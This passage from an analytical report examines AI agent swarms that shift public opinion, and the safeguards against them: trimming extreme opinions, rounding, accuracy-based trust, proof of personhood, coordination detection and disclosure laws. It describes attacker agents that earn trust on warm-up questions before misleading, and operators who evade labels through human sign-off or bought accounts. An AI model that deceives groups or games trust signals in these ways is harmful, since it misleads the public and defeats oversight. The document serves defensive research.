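A campaign can also affect a population without changing anyone's attitude. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interview Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and pays influencers to spread them. The researchers followed 11 false stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife.

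The stories were easy to trace because they contained unusual words. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy together with Cartier until a story claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on its jewellery. Warren and Linvill's team counted the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy and found that, in the week after a story appeared, an average of about 8% of them also contained the story's keyword.

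Of all the evidence from real platforms, this comes closest to showing collective change. The share before each story was close to zero and would almost certainly have stayed there without it. But the share measures what people talked about rather than what they believed, since someone who mocks or debunks the Cartier story also uses the word. The 11 stories were well documented, so the average may also be higher than for stories that nobody noticed. And the campaign relied on human influencers, so it shows what a coordinated operation can do rather than what AI agents have done.

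A survey of attitudes like the one in 2016 would probably miss such an effect. Linvill argues that it can still matter, because policymakers may mistake what people are discussing for what people think. A few powerful people would then see an apparent majority, even if the public's views stayed the same.

### Why simulated audiences don't fill the gap

Because experiments on real platforms are difficult and can be unethical, some researchers simulate the audience as well as the campaign. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes one simulation with 100,000 artificial civilians. Its main results come from smaller simulations that compared 10,000 civilians with and without 1,000 agents running a campaign, in 13 pairs of runs for each of two campaigns. On a 0-to-10 scale, one campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, and the other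 lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three shifts were statistically significant.

The size of these shifts depends on a formula that the researchers chose. Each time a civilian sees a relevant post, the civilian's score changes by

persuasiveness × trust in the source × civilian's update weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence.

A language model rates the post's persuasiveness and direction and gives its confidence in the rating. The researchers set the update rate. Doubling it would roughly double the shifts, and the simulation provides no way to determine which rate is right for people. The formula also leaves out anchoring, which most limits a persistent agent. Statistical significance means only that the campaign's effect was consistent across runs. More runs would lower the p-values without adding any information about people. Olejnik and colleagues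 state that the results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

Other simulations use language models instead of a fixed formula to determine how the audience reacts, so the results depend on the model and the setup. In the simulations by He and colleagues, adding 20 agents to a population of 200 had no detectable effect. In a separate test with a population of 50, a single agent that everyone could see raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9%. The paper presents the first result as evidence of a critical mass and the second as evidence of the power of visibility. Only data on people could show which setup is closer to a real forum.

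Simulated audiences can also lack features that matter for collective belief. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), each of the 30 agents has a single, public opinion. The agents can't stay silent for strategic reasons or believe something other than what they say, so the simulation can't produce a spiral of silence. According to the paper, agents instructed to campaign for one side also may not argue for it.

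*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage in spreading messages across several sources when the audience's exposure stayed the same. Song and colleagues found such an advantage with people, but only on one of their two topics. The simulation's audience consisted of language models, so its result can't refute the finding in people.

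Researchers can still use simulations to work out what a campaign would look like in a platform's records, or which assumptions matter most. To predict how far a campaign would shift public beliefs, they would first have to set the update rate from measurements of how real readers respond to posts in their own feeds.

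## Safeguards and the conditions they remove

An agent can shift a group's beliefs only if people give its opinions some weight. The shift is larger if the operator runs many accounts, places them well in the network and keeps their stated opinions fixed. A safeguard weakens one of these conditions, but honest people can meet them too. A few doctors who keep warning about a dangerous drug are as persistent as an operator's agents, and a rule that doesn't distinguish between the two will also reduce the doctors' influence.

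### Discarding extreme opinions

A simple way to reduce an agent's weight is to leave the highest and lowest opinions out of the average. In each group in this table, the people's own average is 0.40 and the agents argue for 1.0.

| Group of ten | Plain average | Average without the highest and lowest opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nine people at 0.4, one agent | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Seven people at 0.4, three agents | 0.58 | 0.55 |
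| Nine people spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, one agent | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Trimming the highest and lowest opinion removes the agent's influence entirely when nine people agree and one agent doesn't. Against three agents, it removes only one of them. Dropping three opinions at each end would restore the average to 0.40, so whoever sets the rule needs to know roughly how many agents there are. When people disagree among themselves, trimming barely helps, because it removes a sincere opinion from the low end along with the agent's from the high end.

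Engineers have studied a repeated version of this rule for networks of sensors and robots. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, have every participant follow these steps in each round, where F is the largest number of misbehaving participants that the designers want to withstand:

1. Sort the values received from contacts.
2. Discard the F highest of those above one's own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F. Do the same with the lowest of those below it.
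3. Average the rest, including one's own value.

Honest participants who do this can never leave the range of their own starting values, whatever the network looks like. Getting them to agree is harder. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of four honest participants use the rule with F = 2. Each participant hears the other three members of their own group and two members of the other group. If one group starts at 20 and the other at 80, everyone discards both outside opinions as extreme, so the safeguard alone keeps the groups at 20 and 80 forever.

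LeBlanc and colleagues prove exactly how well connected a network must be to avoid this when it contains at most F misbehaving participants, each of whom shows everyone the same value. For any two groups in the network that don't overlap, either every member of one group must have at least F+1 contacts outside it, or at least F+1 people across both groups must have that many contacts outside their own group. Someone who may discard F outside opinions needs F+1 of them to be sure of keeping one. The second option requires F+1 such people because F of them could be agents. If every person might have as many as F agents among their contacts, the network is sure to reach agreement when, in any two such groups, at least one person has at least 2F+1 contacts outside their own group. Some networks with fewer connections also reach agreement.

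The operator of a social network couldn't easily check this. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) calls the check computationally prohibitive in large networks and tests an alternative, the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, in which participants stay anchored to their starting values. In a sparse network where each participant had three contacts and two participants were malicious, anchoring did better than trimming. The comparison used the best anchor weight, which a real group wouldn't know in advance. But people already have some attachment to their initial opinions, and anchoring doesn't require anyone to know the number of agents.

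The guarantee is also weak for political opinions. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that a persistent participant may still be able to choose where the group ends up within the range of honest values. That limit is useful for thermometers that all read between 19 and 21 degrees, but if honest opinions on a policy run from 0 to 100, the participant may be able to move the group anywhere on that scale.

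The rule disadvantages people with unusual views. Suppose someone supports a war, as do 17 of their 20 contacts, and the other three oppose it. With F = 3, the rule discards all three opposing opinions every round. A platform can't make people apply this rule, but it could apply the rule to what it calculates for them, such as average ratings and summaries of comments. It could then at least publish the discarded opinions separately, so that readers know they exist.

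### Rounding opinions

Amir and colleagues propose a fix to the DeGroot rule that doesn't require knowing the number of agents. Everyone holds opinions on a coarse scale, such as multiples of 10. In each round, a person rounds the opinions they see to that scale, averages them and rounds the result. If the average falls exactly halfway between two values, they pick the one closer to their current opinion.

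Suppose people on a large grid all start with a view of 50, and each repeatedly adopts the average view of their eight neighbours, rounded to the nearest 10. One agent on the grid always argues for 100. Each of the agent's neighbours sees seven people at 50 and the agent at 100, an average of 56.25, which rounds to 60. People one step further out have at most three neighbours at 60, so the average they see is at most 53.75, which rounds back to 50. The agent's eight neighbours stay at 60 and everyone else stays at 50. Under the DeGroot rule, which has no rounding, the agent would eventually bring the whole grid to 100.

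Rounding also stops the slow drift that misreadings can cause. If people round opinions to the nearest ten, someone who hears every opinion as one point too high will still round each one to the correct value.

Amir and colleagues prove that, on certain networks, an agent's influence ends at some distance from it, and people beyond that distance very probably come close to the truth. A finer scale makes their estimates more accurate but lets the agent's influence reach further. The proof assumes limits on how many contacts anyone has and how fast the number of people grows with distance. A grid meets both conditions, but a social network with celebrities may not. Distance also offers little protection if a few steps lead from anyone to almost everyone.

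An operator can also give every person on the grid an agent among their eight contacts. Everyone then stops at 60, or at 80 if each person has two agents. The coarsest scale, with only two opinions, turns the rule into a majority rule, and groups that follow majorities can have a critical mass.

Rounding limits the spread of true news as well as lies. If the account at 100 belonged to the only person who knew the water was contaminated, her neighbours would move 10 points and the warning would not spread beyond them.

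### Trust based on past answers

A group could instead listen less to participants who have often been wrong. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests this in groups of four to eight language-model agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One agent, the attacker, had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. For questions that the group got right without an attacker, the researchers counted how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one.

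The Friedkin-Johnsen model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs in these discussions. That is a much better fit than *Network Topology Does Not Matter* found for simple averaging in small models, though the models here were mostly larger and the rule let agents stay anchored to their initial beliefs. The equations suggest three ways to weaken an attacker, all of which generally helped: adding honest agents, making them more stubborn, and reducing the weight they give the attacker. But stubborn agents find it harder to agree, and a stubborn agent that is honestly mistaken pulls the group in the wrong direction just as an attacker would.

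To reduce the attacker's weight, the system's owner first gave every agent ten warm-up questions with known answers. Each agent's trust score was the square of its accuracy, so 80% correct gave a score of 0.64. The owner then showed each agent's score next to its messages and told the other agents to treat the scores as the main factor in deciding.

| Model | Attack success without a defence | With warm-up scores | If the attacker answers the warm-up correctly | The same, with scores updated later |
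|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The scores worked well against an attacker that was always wrong, but they were far worse than no defence when the attacker answered correctly during the warm-up, because the other agents were then told to believe it. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions undid much of the harm, but with three of the five models the attack still succeeded more often than it did without scores. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* describes this attack as a worst case, because a real attacker wouldn't be told which questions were the warm-up.

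On a public forum, an operator could work out without being told how to exploit trust based on past accuracy. Their agent could report football results accurately for a year and then start arguing about an election. A forum also has no owner who knows the right answers, and many political questions have none. Where right answers do exist, this kind of trust is fairer to minorities than trimming extreme opinions, because someone who disagrees with everybody keeps their weight as long as they turn out to be right.

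### One account per person

Proof of personhood is a way to stop one operator from posing as many people. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, and gives them a digital credential. A platform can then verify that an account has a valid credential and that nobody has used it for another account there. With suitable cryptography, the platform doesn't have to learn the person's name.

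The credential limits the number of accounts but doesn't control who writes the posts. A person can hand a verified account to an agent, and an operator can pay a thousand people for theirs. A market for accounts already exists. IntelEye, the Israeli company in the 2026 reports, said it had bought 10,000. Schroeder and colleagues count stronger proof of identity among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but say it isn't a complete solution. They suggest repeating the check periodically because thieves can hijack verified accounts.

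It also suggests symbolic subscription fees. At a dollar a month, 10,000 accounts would cost $120,000 a year, which might stop a hobbyist but not a government. The fee would also keep out some people in poor countries.

The privacy objections to identity checks are serious. Biometric checks, such as face or eye scans, create data that someone can steal or misuse. Schroeder and colleagues also note that millions of people online have no identity documents. Dissidents and whistleblowers may need accounts that nobody can trace to them. Verified but anonymous posting would help them only if they trust the issuer of the credential, which in some countries would be the government they are criticizing.

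Uneven take-up can distort what people see, too. Suppose a population is evenly split on policing, but 40% of one side get a credential and only 20% of the other side do, because its members distrust the authorities. On a forum limited to verified accounts, the first side would make up 67% of members, so it would look like the majority even though none of the accounts were fake.

### Detecting coordinated accounts

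A platform can also look for groups of accounts that one operator controls. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan live traffic continuously for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, and to let outsiders audit the results. This method examines who is posting and how, so nobody has to judge whether the posts are true.

Judging accounts in groups is much more reliable than judging them one at a time. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are agents, and a detector catches 90% of agents but wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 900 agents and 9,990 people, so 92% of the flagged accounts belong to people. But if its mistakes were independent, it would flag five or more people in a group of ten only about once in 40 million such groups. Grimme similarly combined detectors, pooling suspected AI text by user, time and topic, and the method recovered clear patterns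 in artificial campaigns planted among real posts.

But the detector's mistakes aren't independent. Members of a tenants' union may all post the same appeal on the evening before a council vote, and people who write in a second language may all polish their posts with the same chatbot. The detector would then wrongly flag whole groups at once, mostly small, organized groups that have few other ways to be heard. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a swarm is hard to tell from a sudden grassroots campaign, and expect operators to train their agents to imitate such campaigns.

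The benefit of a detector that misses some agents depends on how people update their opinions. In a group that averages opinions, with an anchor weight of 0.05, removing half of the agents with a combined influence weight of 0.05 cuts the eventual shift from 49% of the gap to 32%. If people instead follow the majority of three random opinions, agents who make up 12% of the group eventually spread their view to everyone, but if they make up only 6%, the view levels off at about 8% of the group. Under this rule, the platform would have to act before the new view gains a majority, because soon after that it would keep spreading without the agents.

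Exposing the agents can also do harm. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure because it leaves people unsure whom to believe, and that people can discredit real opponents by calling them bots. Their goal for detection is to make campaigns harder and more expensive to run, rather than to stop them all.

### Limits on reach

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* also varied the attacker's position in groups of six. The attack succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was the hub through which all messages passed, 33% when everyone could hear everyone, and 24% when the attacker could speak only to an honest hub.

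The equations suggest that the difference could be far greater in large groups. People with an anchor weight of 0.05 who hear only the agent end up 95% of the way to its view. If they also hear everyone else and give the agent a weight of 0.01, they end up 16% of the way. A platform can therefore limit an account's influence without silencing it, by making sure that no account, or group of accounts under common control, fills much of anyone's feed.

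Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms discount artificial engagement when they rank posts, so that agents can't push one another's posts up by liking them. A platform could also exclude suspected agents' reactions from the data that train its recommender, which would block the indirect influence that Pescetelli and colleagues simulated. Both measures depend on detecting agents, so they will also affect some people mistaken for agents. But they are gentler than a ban, because those people can still post and their followers can still read them.

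A limit on direct reach won't stop a view that travels from person to person. In simulations by Keijzer and Mäs, bots with fewer links sometimes spread a belief further, although nobody has tested that on people. Trimming, or discarding extreme opinions, requires many links between communities, but Cabrera and colleagues found that a minority kept its voice better when its community had few such links. Rewiring a platform to make trimming safe could therefore also silence the people who hold extreme opinions.

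A ranking system that stops using engagement needs another signal to rank posts by. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms and users to fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame if AI posts flood feeds. Celebrities and politicians would gain attention, while a newcomer with a good argument would be harder to find. That would restore the kind of network in which, according to Golub and Jackson, a crowd fails to find the truth because a few members have too much influence.

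### Telling people who is an AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Under the Act, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. The Act also requires organizations to disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

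State laws in the United States are narrower. A California law that took effect on 1 July 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Bot operators can comply by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot, and the law places no duty on platforms. It does not cover an agent that argues about vaccines without trying to sell anything or influence a vote. Utah's rules, in effect since May 2024, mainly apply to businesses and licensed professionals who use AI to deal with customers.

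These laws may not cover posts that a person has reviewed. The California law defines a bot as an account on which all or substantially all posts are not the result of a person's actions, and the European exception covers reviewed text. An operator could try to avoid either law by having someone approve each post, a step the Zurich researchers took on Reddit. State-backed campaigns are unlikely to comply with either law.

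Even if every agent were disclosed, their influence might not fall much. AI labels made no significant difference in the newer labelling experiment, and players' reluctance to copy suspected AI partners faded where agents were most common. Disclosure still respects people's wish to know whom they are talking to, and it would let researchers measure how much of a discussion comes from agents.

A more useful label would show which accounts share an operator. Five accounts that agree are much weaker evidence if they all repeat one source than if they are independent. Readers can't tell which is the case from an "AI" label on each account, but they can from "one of 50 accounts run by the same company". Honest operators could add this information themselves, but accounts run by others would have to be detected. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account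 for coordinated behaviour, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. Corrections matter because readers would give almost no weight to a real person's opinion while the account was wrongly labelled.

### Agents that can change their minds

Developers and honest operators can stop an agent from holding persistently to one view. In a group where no member is anchored to a view, an agent that gives the others' views as much weight as they give its view will move as far toward them as they move toward it.

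However, an agent that moves towards whatever people say is open to manipulation by other agents and will give up a correct answer. It should respond to evidence, such as a new study, rather than to fifty accounts repeating a slogan. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* suggests instructing agents to examine a claim step by step before accepting it, and connecting them to databases of verified facts. In its own experiments, though, the smallest model, Ministral 3 14B, stayed highly vulnerable whatever instructions it received.

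A forum that admits several agents can use different models for them, so that they don't all make the same mistakes. This will probably help only a little, because models from different companies share many errors. Giving the agents different sources might help more, as it did for the local aggregators that Acemoglu and colleagues studied.

A forum can also limit how many agents it admits. No experiment supports a single safe share of agents, since the describing game had only one group at each share and the traffic game didn't involve opinions. It makes more sense to cap agents' share of the posts people read than of accounts, and to start with a low cap that can be raised later, because a shift in members' opinions is hard to undo.

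None of this restrains an operator who wants a persistent agent. Schroeder and colleagues hope that leading AI companies will submit their models to standard tests of persuasiveness. Such tests would be informative, but they wouldn't stop operators who modify open models, as the operators in the 2026 campaigns did.

### Shields, money and an observatory

Some of the other proposals in the *Science* article don't require anyone to remove a post. One is an optional "AI shield", a filter that labels posts likely to come from a swarm and lets each user hide them. The filter could score posts on the user's own device to protect their privacy. Because users decide for themselves what to hide, the shield is one of the least dangerous proposals for honest minorities.

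The shield would also protect its users less than they might expect. Suppose everyone in a group has an anchor weight of 0.05 and gives an agent a weight of 0.01, and then a fifth of them turn on a perfect shield. The group's average shift toward the agent's view falls from 16% to 13%. Shielded users still move 12.5% of the way, compared with 13.4% for the others, because they hear the people the agent has influenced. To work well, the shield would have to be on by default, so the platform would be choosing for most people. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that if users' feedback feeds a shared warning system, swarms could approve their own posts and report their opponents.

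Other proposals address financial incentives. Platforms have a reason to tolerate fake accounts, since these inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users who can't recognize the accounts won't leave because of them. Schroeder and colleagues therefore recommend publishing audited figures on bot traffic, withholding payment for posts that swarms spread, and removing platforms that break the rules from app stores and advertising markets. They also recognize that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms it dislikes. The measures could hurt companies that sell fake engagement, but they would do less against a state-backed campaign, which doesn't need to make a profit.

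The article also proposes an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, nonprofits and international bodies that would collect evidence in a standard form and publish verified reports of incidents. The observatory's most valuable use might be to measure how well remedies work. The article gives no estimate of how far any of its remedies would reduce a swarm's influence, and nobody could make one from the present evidence. If the observatory had access to platform data, it could compare communities where a remedy started early with communities where it started late.

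### Helpful bots and who directs them

Agents might also be used to spread accurate information. *BotSim* (Ng and Carley, 2026) simulates a population in which bad bots spread conspiracy theories, some helpful bots correct false posts, and other helpful bots publish accurate information. People who take in enough conspiracy posts become believers and then share only conspiracy posts. Publishing worked better than correcting because it took half as many bots to prevent the entire population from being converted. Preventing believers from becoming a majority took at least 1.6 publishing bots for each bad bot.

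At the default setting of one bad bot for every five people, that means 200 bad bots and 320 helpful ones among 1,000 people. Because bots in the model post twice as much as people, they would write just over half of all new posts. Schroeder and colleagues warn against such an outcome, where defensive posts crowd out human voices, and want defensive agents to act only where someone has verified manipulation.

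The averaging rules also suggest that countering an operator's bots with an equal number of truthful ones achieves little. In a group without anchors, a truthful agent would need nine times the false agent's weight to bring people nine-tenths of the way back to the truth. If people start near the truth and have an anchor weight of 0.05, a false agent with a weight of 0.01 moves them 16% of the way to its view, and adding an equally strong truthful agent reduces this only to 14%. Most of the protection comes from people's own anchors. Schroeder and colleagues add that honest operators are at a disadvantage, since platforms often reward outrage and honest operators can't impersonate people or exploit their fears.

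The experiment by Proma and colleagues offers some evidence from human participants in favour of helpful bots, but it used statements that were objectively true or false. In Ng and Carley's model, too, every post is either good or bad information, and helpful bots never make a mistake. On a real platform, somebody first has to sort good information from bad. Schroeder and colleagues call professional fact-checkers remarkably accurate and consistent, but in the comparison with Grok, fact-checkers often disagreed with one another.

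The *Science* article calls defensive agents perhaps the most dangerous of its remedies, because a government could use them to suppress dissent or help itself win elections. It would allow them only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and clear labels on everything they post. These conditions are sensible, but the governments most tempted to misuse the agents are the least likely to accept them. Even a careful government could be wrong. Early in an epidemic, for example, officials and the persistent minority who dispute their advice may both be sincere, and bots that repeat the advice would make it harder to find out who is right.

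Bots that don't promote a conclusion, such as the one that added missing arguments to small online discussions, are easier to justify. Someone still has to choose which arguments count as missing, but people on every side can check whether their own arguments are included.
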